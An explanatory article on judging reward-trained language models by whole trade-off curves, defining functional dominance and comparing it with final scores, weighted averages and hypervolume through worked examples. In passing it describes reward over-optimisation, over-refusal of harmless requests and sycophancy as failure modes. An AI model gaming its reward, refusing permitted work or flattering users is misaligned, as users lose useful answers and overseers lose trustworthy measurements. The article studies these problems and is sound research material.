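# Comparing reward-optimised models by whole trade-off curves: when one training method dominates another at every level of task performance

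## How models are trained on a reward, and why one score does not compare them

Developers usually build a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, in two phases. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text, and post-training adapts it for use. Much of post-training consists of raising the reward, a numerical score that stands for how good the model's answers are. Raising the reward usually makes the model worse in some other way. For example, it may lose skills or begin to refuse harmless requests. Researchers who propose a new training method therefore often report two quantities. They say the method "dominates" an older one, or has a better frontier, when it gives at least as much of the second quantity at every level of the first, and more at some level. This relation can be described as functional dominance. To judge a claim of dominance, readers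 need to know something about how reward training works and which settings change its outcome.

### Policies and rewards

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defines a language model as any map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. For example, when asked for a prime number, a model might give "7" a probability of 0.3 and "2" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other texts. It then draws its answer from that distribution. The model builds the answer from tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, such a rule for choosing responses is called a policy. Papers on reward training use "policy" and "language model" interchangeably,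 and they write π(y | x) for the probability that policy π gives answer y to prompt x.

A reward r(x, y) is a number assigned to one answer y to one prompt x. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this setting is simpler than textbook reinforcement learning, where an agent takes a long sequence of actions. Here the whole answer usually counts as a single action with a single reward, and it does not affect which prompt comes next.

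For some tasks, such as maths problems with known solutions or code that must pass a set of tests, a program can compute the reward by checking the answer. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Programs can't check answers to open-ended requests this way, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, and is about 73% when r₁ exceeds r₂ by 1. Training a policy against such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

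A learned reward is a proxy reward, the score that training uses. It stands in for the true reward, such as how useful an answer is to the person who asked, because nobody can compute the true reward directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaces the human judges with a "gold-standard" reward model and treats its score as the true reward, which makes the true reward measurable in those experiments.

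Training hard on a proxy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. This is called over-optimisation, and Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised model scores well on both because it has become better at producing what the proxy rewards. Typical results are long, confident answers that a reward model scores highly but that help nobody. Testing on fresh prompts therefore exposes the problem only if the test uses something other than the proxy.

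### The KL-penalised objective

The usual defence is to reward the model for good answers and to charge it for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The expectation is the average reward over prompts from a dataset D and answers that the policy itself generates. The policy π_ref is the reference model, from which reward training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's:

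$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows large when the trained model puts much of its probability on answers that were very unlikely under the reference model. Researchers often call it a distance, though it is not strictly one, because swapping the two models changes the value. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so developers estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

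*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, preserves variety in the output, and prevents a collapse onto single high-reward answers.

The coefficient β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one leaves more room to raise the reward. At β = 0 only the reward counts, which, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, opens the door to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the model could do before. For any β above zero the objective has an exact solution:

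$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities again add up to 1. It also determines the highest reward attainable at a given KL divergence, though real training only approximates it.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the role of β concrete. A prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 under the reference model and true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. Suppose that the spurious score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The proxy rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the rarest and worst answer earns the most. The exact solution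 gives these averages:

| Policy | Probability of the worst answer | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

With the moderate penalty, probability moves mostly from the second answer to the first, and both the proxy and the true quality rise. With the weak penalty, the policy gives the worst answer six times in seven. The last row has the highest proxy score, so anyone who saw only that column would choose it.

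Papers use β differently, which can confuse readers. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, now train without the penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that train with β = 0. The resulting model's KL divergence can still be measured, even though no penalty limited it during training. Other papers multiply the reward by β instead of the penalty. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), the penalty has the coefficient 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

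### The methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, without using a reward. It raises the probability of each token in the examples, as pretraining does for ordinary text. Developers usually run SFT before reward training, and the resulting model often serves as the reference model. Researchers also compare SFT with reward training as another way to teach the same task.

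In each round of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates answers and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected outcome. PPO then makes tokens more likely where the outcome was better than expected and less likely where it was worse. It also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the desired direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective. Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round, and the KL penalty limits its total drift from the reference model.

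Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the value function. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for π* to express the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When they substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model, the prompt-only term cancels, leaving a loss on a fixed set of preference pairs. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference model.

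Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025). It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Setting n = 1 gives the reference model, and a larger n selects more strongly for a high score. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, caution that a larger n can amplify errors in the score, so best-of-n sampling can also over-optimise. Since the procedure defines a distribution over answers, researchers can measure its KL divergence and compare the procedure with trained models.

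These methods differ in whose answers the model learns from. Training is on-policy when the current model generates the answers, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as human writers, another model or an older version of the same one. PPO and GRPO were derived as on-policy methods, but in practice they drift slightly off-policy, because developers often make several updates on one batch of answers, and after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. SFT on a fixed dataset is off-policy, and so is DPO by default, though some variants of DPO generate new answers during training. Lambert also notes a looser usage in work on preferences, where answers count as on-policy if the same model generated them before preference training began.

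Each of these names can refer to many different trained models. A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses and training doesn't learn, such as β or the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run, and a long run can produce dozens. The seed is the starting state of the random number generator, which affects things like the order of the data and the answers the model samples. Runs that differ only in seed still produce different models. For a new base model, Lambert advises trying ten learning rates over a wide range, narrowing the range and trying again, and then running several seeds on the best few settings. A published score for "PPO" or "GRPO" is therefore the score of one model that somebody selected from many.

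### What a single score leaves out

Task performance here means the score a method is trained to raise, measured on tasks held out of training. A side measure is a second quantity that training may worsen, signed so that higher is better. The literature uses four main kinds of side measure.

KL divergence from the reference model is the easiest measure to compute, and plots of reward against it are common. The sign convention makes it a negative number. Users don't notice KL divergence itself, so it matters only as an indicator of other kinds of damage.

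People care about whether a model keeps its earlier abilities after it is trained on a reward. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) calls the forgetting of pretrained abilities under RLHF the "alignment tax". Researchers measure it by testing skills that the reward did not target. The choice of tests matters because the tax may be larger for some abilities than for others. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the tax does not affect every form of knowledge retrieval alike.

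Output diversity is the variety among a model's answers to the same prompt. A model that almost always gives the same answer to a prompt can score well on average but gain little from best-of-n sampling, because the n answers to choose from are nearly identical.

Safety behaviour covers how a model responds to harmful or manipulative requests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a high reward-model score is not enough and that adversarial prompts and safety tests are also needed. Safety is hard to measure with one number. For example, a count of refusals would have given credit to some 2023 chat models for refusing to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Lambert also lists the opposite fault, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

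Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer trains one reference model with two methods and tests the results on held-out maths problems and on general-knowledge questions. The reference model scored 70% in general knowledge. Method A ends at 74% in maths and 61% in general knowledge, and method B ends at 71% and 67%. A table of maths scores puts A three points ahead but does not show that A lost nine points in general knowledge. Adding the general-knowledge scores does not establish which method is better, because each method leads on one measure.

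A's lead may come from a better method, but it could equally come from a longer run or a smaller β. To compare the methods at B's level of performance, we would need the checkpoint at which A reached 71% in maths. A was the better method at that level if the checkpoint scored 69% in general knowledge, and the worse one if it scored 64%. The published end points are compatible with either score.

Where to stop training is also a matter of taste. Lambert reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 preferred a final checkpoint with higher maths, coding and reasoning scores to others that did best on chat benchmarks. Another team with the same checkpoints but different priorities could have released a different model, and the method's reported scores would have been different. Comparing the methods themselves requires a curve for each, showing what it can preserve at each level of task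 performance, so that they can be compared at equal performance.

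## What it means for one curve to lie above another everywhere

A training method can produce many models, so comparing two methods means comparing two collections of models. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) identifies each trained model by an algorithm A and a set of hyperparameters λ. Testing a model gives its operating point (p, s), where p is its task performance and s is its side measure. S_A is the set of all operating points of method A. It includes those of checkpoints from the middle of a run, since a developer could release any of them.

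### The trade-off curve

For each performance level p, the trade-off curve gives the best side measure among the method's models that perform at least as well as p:

$$f_A(p)=\max\{\,s \;:\; (q,s)\in S_A,\; q\ge p\,\}$$

If no model reaches level p, the curve equals minus infinity there, so any method that reaches p counts as better at that level.

The condition is "at least p" rather than "exactly p" because a few dozen runs rarely include a model that scores exactly 65%, and someone who needs 65% would be happy with a model that scores 70% and retains as much. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, build their curves the same way for unlearning, the removal of particular information from a trained model. For each method, they take the best utility (performance on what the model should keep) at or above a given level of forgetting. Forgetting corresponds to task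 performance here, and utility to the side measure.

A trade-off curve never rises as p increases. Every model that scores at least 70 also scores at least 60, so the models that qualify at 70 are a subset of those that qualify at 60. The best side measure in the subset can't exceed the best in the full set, and the same argument works for any other two levels. On a plot, the curve looks like a staircase that stays flat up to the performance of some model, then drops to the next step.

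Adding a model to the set can raise the curve or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, so failed runs don't count against a method. The curve therefore shows what a method achieves with well-chosen settings, but not how hard those settings are to find. Joshi and colleagues report a difference in this difficulty between SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model learns from its own answers under the guidance of a copy that can see a correct demonstration. SDFT had a wider range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting. Two methods could differ in this way and still have identical curves.

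### Dominance on a range

Let R be a range of performance levels, such as 50 to 70. Method A weakly dominates method B on R if f_A(p) ≥ f_B(p) at every level p in R. Two methods with the same curve weakly dominate each other, so weak dominance doesn't imply that one is better. A functionally dominates B on R if A weakly dominates B and f_A(p) > f_B(p) at one or more levels in R. The curves cross on R if A is higher at some level in R and B is higher at another. Where both curves are at minus infinity, they count as equal. So on any range, two curves are identical, one functionally dominates the other, or they cross.

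"Functional dominance" is a description rather than an established term. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses more typical wording. It varies the main settings of three fine-tuning methods, plots what each model learned against what it forgot, and concludes that its own method "Pareto dominates, learning more while forgetting less". Readers have to work out which levels of task performance this claim covers.

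Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PlugMem*, write the condition out. Their subject is not reward training but memory for AI agents, meaning stored text that an agent consults before it acts. They say that their method dominates a baseline if

$$I_{\text{ours}}(L)\;\ge\;I_{\text{base}}(L)\quad\text{for all } L$$

over the relevant domain. L is the number of memory tokens that the agent reads, and I is the amount of useful information they add to its decision. In the terms used here this is weak dominance, because nothing in the formula requires a strict lead at any L.

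### A worked example

Suppose that two methods each produce three models, and that the side measure is retention, the score on abilities that the model had before training. The figures are invented and free of the noise that real runs would have. Method A has models at (50, 70), (60, 68) and (70, 62), with performance first and retention second. Method B has models at (50, 66), (60, 60) and (74, 50). The two curves are as follows:

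| Performance level p | A's best retention | B's best retention | Higher curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 70 | 66 | A |
| Above 50, up to 60 | 68 | 60 | A |
| Above 60, up to 70 | 62 | 50 | A |
| Above 70, up to 74 | none | 50 | B |
| Above 74 | none | none | equal |

B would rank first in a table of final scores, with 74 against A's 70. Yet A retains more at every level up to 70, by 4 points at first, then 8, then 12. B's strongest model is already included in the third row, since a model that scores 74 also meets a requirement of 65 or 70, but it retains less than A's model at 70.

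A dominates B up to 70, but not over B's full range. A has no model above 70, so its curve there is at minus infinity while B's is at 50, and the curves cross. If further training then gives A a model at (75, 55), A's curve rises to 55 between 70 and 75, above B's 50, and A dominates at every level that either method reaches. The first three models didn't show whether A could reach 74, so a reader who saw only those couldn't have known whether the method had reached its limit or the run had ended early.

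We can check this without drawing the curves. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) extends dominance from single points to finite sets, so that one set dominates another if every point in the second is dominated by some point in the first. A therefore weakly dominates B if, for each of B's models, A has one that is at least as good on both measures. A's (50, 70) weakly dominates B's (50, 66), and A's (60, 68) weakly dominates B's (60, 60). None of A's models weakly dominates B's (74, 50) until A gains the model at (75, 55).

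Over the full range, the check gives the same answer as comparing the curves. If A's curve is at least as high as B's everywhere, then for every B model, A has a match that performs at least as well and retains at least as much. Conversely, if every B model has such a match, then the model that sets B's curve at performance level p has a match in A that also performs at p or better, so A's curve is at least as high there.

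Definitions differ in how much more they require than weak dominance. *Dominance Move* (2017) calls one set "better" than another if it weakly dominates the other and the reverse doesn't hold. That relation is functional dominance over the full range. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) lists the same relation alongside a stricter one, in which every model of B must have a match in A that is strictly better on at least one measure. The stricter relation suits reward training poorly because both methods often start from the same reference model. If that model counts as an operating point of each, A needs a model that improves on it without any loss. Suppose the reference model sits at (40, 72). Both curves then equal 72 at every level up to 40, and no other model in the example matches that retention, so A fails the stricter relation. With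 the reference model included, A still has the higher curve at every level above 40 that either method reaches, so it still counts as "better" than B.

### Dominance between models and between methods

Papers also use "dominates" for single models. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, gives the usual definition, under which one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on one or more. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (2026) defines dominance between two trained models by how much each forgets and how far each falls short on new tasks, so lower numbers are better. It defines a frontier for "a given algorithmic class", which extends the idea from single models to methods because each class of algorithm gets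 its own frontier.

Method A can dominate method B even if some of A's models don't dominate some of B's. In the example, A's (50, 70) doesn't dominate B's (60, 60) because it performs worse, but the comparison at level 60 uses a different model of A. One model can also dominate another without its method dominating the other method. If A also had a botched run at (45, 40), B's (50, 66) would dominate that model, but A's curve would not change. Comparing one model from each method can therefore show that one model dominates the other without settling whether either method dominates.

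The two senses of dominance are easy to confuse. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, advises plotting each method's points, joining them in the order of the setting that produced them, and comparing the methods' Pareto fronts. This answers the objection that somebody picked a flattering operating point. But the tutorial then counts a method as dominated when a rival matches or beats it on all metrics and beats it on at least one, which is the definition for two models. When methods have several operating points, that definition is ambiguous until we specify which points to compare. Using trade-off curves resolves this, because the comparison is then between the best available models at each level of task performance.

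### Training paths that double back

A plot of one run's checkpoints, joined in the order of training, looks like a trade-off curve but can double back on itself. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots average reward against KL divergence from the reference model in this way, for ordinary RLHF and for a new method, ABC. The ordinary run ends in a hook because its KL divergence grows too large and then shrinks again as training converges, so the run passes through some values of KL divergence twice.

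Suppose that A's three models were checkpoints of one run, with a fourth at (64, 58) between the first and the second. Performance would go from 50 up to 64, back to 60 and then on to 70. It would pass 62 three times, each time at a different retention, so the run would have no single retention at that level. The trade-off curve uses the best retention among the checkpoints that reach performance 62. These are (64, 58) and (70, 62), so the curve's value there is 62. The extra checkpoint doesn't change the curve at any level, because the model at 70 is better on both measures.

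Developers often stop training once KL divergence reaches a target, and *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that a path with a hook can trigger the stop too early. The curve would then be lower because it would lack the later checkpoints. The paper claims a higher reward for ABC at "almost all" values of KL divergence, which is weaker than dominance because the curves could cross at the exceptions.

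The plots in *PlugMem* come from varying a setting rather than following a run, but they can also turn downward. Yang and colleagues find that extra memory helps at first but may eventually make decisions worse. A curve of the best result with at most L tokens could not fall, because an agent with a larger limit can always read fewer tokens.

### Partial order and the choice of range

Functional dominance leaves some pairs of methods unranked, unlike final scores, which rank or tie any two methods. On a fixed range, if A's curve is at least as high as B's and B's is at least as high as C's, then A's is at least as high as C's. Two curves that are each at least as high as the other must be identical. A relation with these properties is called a partial order, where "partial" means that some pairs can be left unranked.

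Suppose a third method, C, has models at (60, 69) and (70, 60). Both A and C retain more than B at every level up to 70, so both dominate B on this range. Neither dominates the other, because A retains more than C at levels up to 50 (70 to 69) and between 60 and 70 (62 to 60), but C retains more between 50 and 60 (69 to 68). As *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* points out, the "better" relation may leave many sets incomparable for this reason.

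Whether A or C dominates depends on the range of levels compared. C dominates A from 51 to 60, and A dominates C from 61 to 70. Either result would mislead a reader who took it to cover the whole range from 50 to 70. Someone who picks the range after seeing the curves can often turn a crossing into dominance, so anyone claiming dominance needs to state the range and give a reason for it that doesn't depend on which method wins.

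*RULE* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning for unlearning, compares only models above a minimum retention score, which it varies from 0.4 to 0.7. It treats models below 0.4 as collapsed and of no real use. Within those limits, it reports the largest area under the curve for its own method. Area is weaker evidence than dominance because a lead at some levels can offset a deficit at others. Between levels 50 and 70, for instance, A has a slightly larger area than C, although C is ahead for half of that range.

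*RULE* sets its limit on the side measure rather than on task performance, and many papers set up the whole comparison this way. Joshi and colleagues fix a forgetting budget, the largest acceptable loss of earlier abilities, and look for the largest gain on the new task within it. Over the full range, this doesn't change which method dominates, because the point-by-point check is symmetric in the two measures. A claim about a restricted range has to be restated, so in the example, "A dominates B at performance levels up to 70" becomes "A dominates B wherever the user requires retention above 50".

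In their results on chemistry questions, the curves for SFT and SDFT may cross. SFT gained 34.6 points on the new task with a budget of 2 percentage points, while SDFT gained 31.2. With a budget of 3 points, SDFT was slightly ahead, by 36.0 to 35.6. Taken at face value, these gains mean that neither method dominates across the two budgets. But SFT's gain at the larger budget had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across three seeds, far more than the 0.4-point difference, so SFT could just as well be ahead at both.

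## Why dominance says more than a higher final score

People who choose between models weigh task performance against the side measure in different ways. One person wants the highest maths score whatever happens to general knowledge, while another rejects every model that has lost more than two points of general knowledge. A final score is enough to guide only the first person. If one method dominates another at every level of task performance, it is the better choice for both of them, and for anyone else who prefers more of each measure to less.

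### Dominance as agreement between all ratings

Let a rating u(p, s) be the value that someone places on a model with performance p and side measure s. It can take any form, as long as it never falls when either measure improves. The average of the two scores is a rating, and so is the lower of the two. Someone who can pick any of a method's models will pick the one they rate highest. For finite sets of models, the following equivalence holds:

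$$f_A(p)\ge f_B(p)\ \text{ for every } p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_{(p,s)\in S_A}u(p,s)\;\ge\;\max_{(p,s)\in S_B}u(p,s)\ \text{ for every rating } u$$

To prove the left-to-right direction, suppose that A's curve is at least as high as B's everywhere. By the point-by-point check in the previous section, each of B's models then has a match in A that is at least as good on both measures. Because u never falls when a measure improves, the match for B's highest-rated model has at least as high a rating under u. A's highest-rated model is therefore rated at least as high as B's.

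For the other direction, suppose that A's best-rated model does at least as well as B's under every rating. Pick any model (p, s) of B, and imagine someone who needs performance of at least p and a side measure of at least s, and who cares about nothing else:

$$u(q,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q\ge p \text{ and } t\ge s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is a valid rating, since improving a model can't make it fail a minimum requirement. B scores 1 under it because the model (p, s) meets its own requirement. A must then also score 1, so A has a model that is at least as good as (p, s) on both measures. The same argument applies to each of B's models, so A's curve is at least as high as B's everywhere.

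The second half of the proof needs only these all-or-nothing ratings. Therefore, A weakly dominates B if A can meet every pair of minimum requirements that B can meet. For functional dominance, A must also be able to meet at least one pair that B can't.

A comparison of final scores uses the single rating u(p, s) = p. If A dominates B over the full range, A's highest performance is at least as high as B's, so dominance settles that comparison. But a higher final score doesn't imply dominance. In the earlier example, B had the higher final score but didn't dominate A.

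### Why weighted averages are not enough

Papers that report two measures often combine them in a weighted average, but a method can win under every choice of weights without dominating. Suppose that the scores are gains over some baseline, that A has models at (0, 10) and (10, 0), and that B has a single model at (4, 4). A's better model averages at least 5 under any weights, while B's model always averages 4, yet neither of A's models matches B's on both measures.

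With weight w on performance and 1 − w on the side measure, A's two models average 10(1 − w) and 10w. Since either w or 1 − w is at least one half, the better of these averages is at least 5. B's model averages 4 whatever the weights, so A's best average is always higher. Yet at performance levels above 0 and up to 4, B's curve is at 4 on the side measure and A's is at 0. Someone who needs a gain of at least 3 on both measures can use B's model but neither of A's. If we rate each model by the lower of its two scores, B's model gets 4 and both of A's get 0.

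The weighted averages don't show this because B's model lies below the straight line between A's two models. For any weights, the points with the same weighted average as B's model form a straight line, and at least one of A's models lies on the better side of it.

This matters for training as well as for scoring. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes a standard approach to training on several rewards, in which developers choose weights, add up the weighted rewards and train a separate model on each weighted sum. If training finds the true maximum, it yields a "supported" model, one that is best under some weighting. If the three models in the example were the only ones attainable, no choice of weights would produce the balanced model, (4, 4).

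A defender of method A could propose tossing a coin for each request to choose which of A's two models answers it. The average gain is then 5 on each measure, which beats B. If we allow such mixtures, and if both measures are averages over requests, then winning under every weighted average does amount to weak dominance. If no mixture of A's models matched one of B's, a straight line would separate that model from all the mixtures, and its slope would give weights under which B won.

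Still, the mixture suits only people who care about averages. It would send half of the requests to a model that gained nothing on the task and the other half to one that gained nothing on the side measure. If the side measure were resistance to harmful requests, for example, a user could repeat a harmful request until it reached the less resistant model.

### The same question for classifiers

Researchers faced this problem earlier with classifiers, programs that sort cases into positives and negatives. A classifier typically gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but raises more false alarms, so one classifier has many operating points.

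One common plot, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, shows the true positive rate (the share of positives the classifier correctly flags) against the false positive rate (the share of negatives it wrongly flags). Another common plot, the precision-recall curve, shows precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate.

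In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) take their definition of dominance from Provost and colleagues (1998). By this definition, one curve dominates when every other curve is "beneath it or equal to it". Davis and Goadrich also report that Provost and colleagues considered accuracy alone misleading and recommended ROC curves instead.

Suppose each missed positive costs c₁ and each false alarm costs c₂. If one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, then for any c₁ and c₂ it has a threshold at which its total cost is no higher than the other's best, so we can recommend it without knowing the costs. Comparing accuracy amounts to setting c₁ equal to c₂, but a hospital that screens for tumours would hardly accept that a missed tumour is only as bad as an unnecessary second scan.

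Davis and Goadrich prove that, for a fixed number of positives and negatives, one curve dominates another in the ROC plot if and only if it dominates in the precision-recall plot. At equal recall, two classifiers have the same number of true positives (TP). The one with fewer false positives (FP) has a lower false positive rate and higher precision, because precision is TP / (TP + FP). The classifiers therefore rank in the same order at each level of recall in both plots, even though the plots can look very different.

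Areas under the curves don't have this stability. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, Davis and Goadrich compare two curves:

| | Area under the ROC curve | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Curve II has a slightly larger area than the other curve on one plot and a much smaller area on the other plot. A dominant curve would have at least as large an area on both plots, so neither curve dominates and the two must cross.

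Replotting KL divergence as its square root, or accuracy as its logarithm, changes the shape of a training method's trade-off curve. It doesn't change which method dominates, because a model that was at least as good on both measures still is. However, replotting can change which method has the larger area or the higher weighted average, so claims based on those numbers depend on the choice of scale.

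The classifier results also limit the coin-toss reply. Davis and Goadrich point out that a weighted coin can reach every point on the straight line between a classifier's two operating points on an ROC plot. Precision is a ratio rather than an average, so mixing can give lower precision than a straight line would suggest. Suppose one threshold gives 5 hits and 5 false alarms, for a precision of 0.50, and another gives 10 hits and 30 false alarms, for a precision of 0.25. A mixture that averages 7 hits has 15 false alarms and a precision of about 0.32, while a straight line between the two points would suggest 0.40. An evaluator therefore has to work out how the side measure behaves when models are mixed before crediting a method with mixtures of its models.

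### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a whole trade-off curve to one number. With two measures, it is the area under the curve down to a reference point (r₁, r₂), which should be worse than every model on both measures:

$$\mathrm{HV}(A)=\int_{r_1}^{\infty}\max\{f_A(p)-r_2,\,0\}\,dp$$

If A's curve is at least as high as B's at every level, the area under it is at least as large. The curves are staircases, so if A's is also higher at some level, it is higher over a range of levels and its area is strictly larger. In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) knew of no other score computed from a single set that always shows, when one set is better than another, that it is not worse.

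But a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. In the earlier example, A has points at (0, 10) and (10, 0) and B has a point at (4, 4). Their curves cross, so neither method dominates. With the reference point at (−1, −1), A's hypervolume is 21 and B's is 25. With it at (−2, −2), A's is 44 and B's is 36. Comparing hypervolumes always produces a ranking or a tie, even when neither method dominates, and here moving the reference point by 1 on each axis reverses the ranking.

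Even a reasonable rule for choosing the reference point can make the ranking of two methods depend on a third. Lee and colleagues take the worst value of each measure across all the methods they compare, then subtract a tenth of the range. For A and B alone, this rule gives (−1, −1), and B scores higher. Adding a third method whose only model is at (−10, −10) moves the reference point to (−12, −12), and A then scores higher, by 384 to 256.

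Lee and colleagues' own results show that a method can rank last on one summary number and first on another. They train Llama 2-7B, a small open language model, to balance two rewards in whatever proportion the user requests. When the task is summarising Reddit posts, the rewards are for the summary's quality and its faithfulness to the post. Of the five methods in their table of results, Panacea has the lowest hypervolume, at 0.79, with the others between 0.92 and 1.48, but it has the highest average weighted reward, at 0.67. That average covers eleven requested weightings and uses the model's output for each request, even if another setting would have scored better.

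So Panacea ranks last on average hypervolume and first on the other measure. The hypervolumes show that Panacea didn't dominate any of the other four methods in all five seeds, because if it had, its average would be at least as high as that method's. They don't show that any of the four dominated Panacea.

### Can several scores together certify dominance?

Adding more scores, such as a measure of how widely a method's models spread out alongside hypervolume, can't in general replace a direct test for dominance. Zitzler and colleagues prove this for scores that are each computed from one set of models at a time. When models are judged on two or more real-valued measures, no rule for comparing two sets by a finite list of such scores gives "yes" exactly when one set functionally dominates the other over the full range.

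The proof starts from a downward-sloping line segment, on which any gain in one measure means a loss in the other. Any set of points on the segment could therefore be the models that some method produces, with none made redundant by another.

Suppose two different collections, X and Y, had the same list of scores, and X contained a model z that Y lacks, along with at least one other model. X is better than a set containing only z. Since Y has the same scores as X, the rule must also rank Y above that set, which is wrong because no model in Y matches z. A similar argument covers collections with only one model each. Different collections therefore need different lists of scores. By a standard result of set theory, a line segment has more collections of points than there are finite lists of real numbers, so there aren't enough lists for each collection to have its own.

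This argument depends on infinite sets, and training runs produce finite ones. Zitzler and colleagues show that the impossibility disappears if the number of models in each set is capped. One number is then enough, because it can encode all the scores by interleaving their digits. A single model at (0.12, 0.34), for example, becomes 0.1324. Anyone can decode the number to recover the scores and check for dominance. Zitzler and colleagues regard this as a theoretical point, since the code doesn't show how much better one set is than another, and a larger code doesn't mean a better method.

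Their second theorem comes closer to what evaluators want from a score. It requires that one set weakly dominate another exactly when each of the first set's scores is at least as high as the second's corresponding score. Even for sets with one model each, this takes at least as many scores as measures, so a single score can't meet the requirement when there are two measures.

For larger sets, the heights of the trade-off curve satisfy this requirement. On a test with 100 questions marked right or wrong, performance can take only 101 values, so 101 heights are enough to determine whether one method weakly dominates another. When performance varies continuously, the list has to be infinite. Zitzler and colleagues note that one infinite list that works has an entry for every possible pair of requirements, recording whether the set meets that pair. These entries are the same all-or-nothing ratings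 as in the proof above. In practice, to support a claim of dominance, an evaluator has to publish the curve or the operating points behind it.

Scores that compare two sets directly avoid the problem. Zitzler and colleagues recommend one called the ε-indicator. Its additive version is the smallest amount we would have to add to both scores of each of A's models for A to weakly dominate B. It is negative if those scores could all drop by some amount and A would still weakly dominate B. A functionally dominates B over the full range exactly when the indicator is zero or less for A against B and above zero for B against A. In the example, A would need 4 extra points to weakly dominate B, and B would need 6 to weakly dominate A, so neither dominates. The sizes of these gaps depend on the units of the two measures, but their signs don't. However, each ordered pair of methods needs its own number,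 so comparing five methods takes twenty numbers instead of five.

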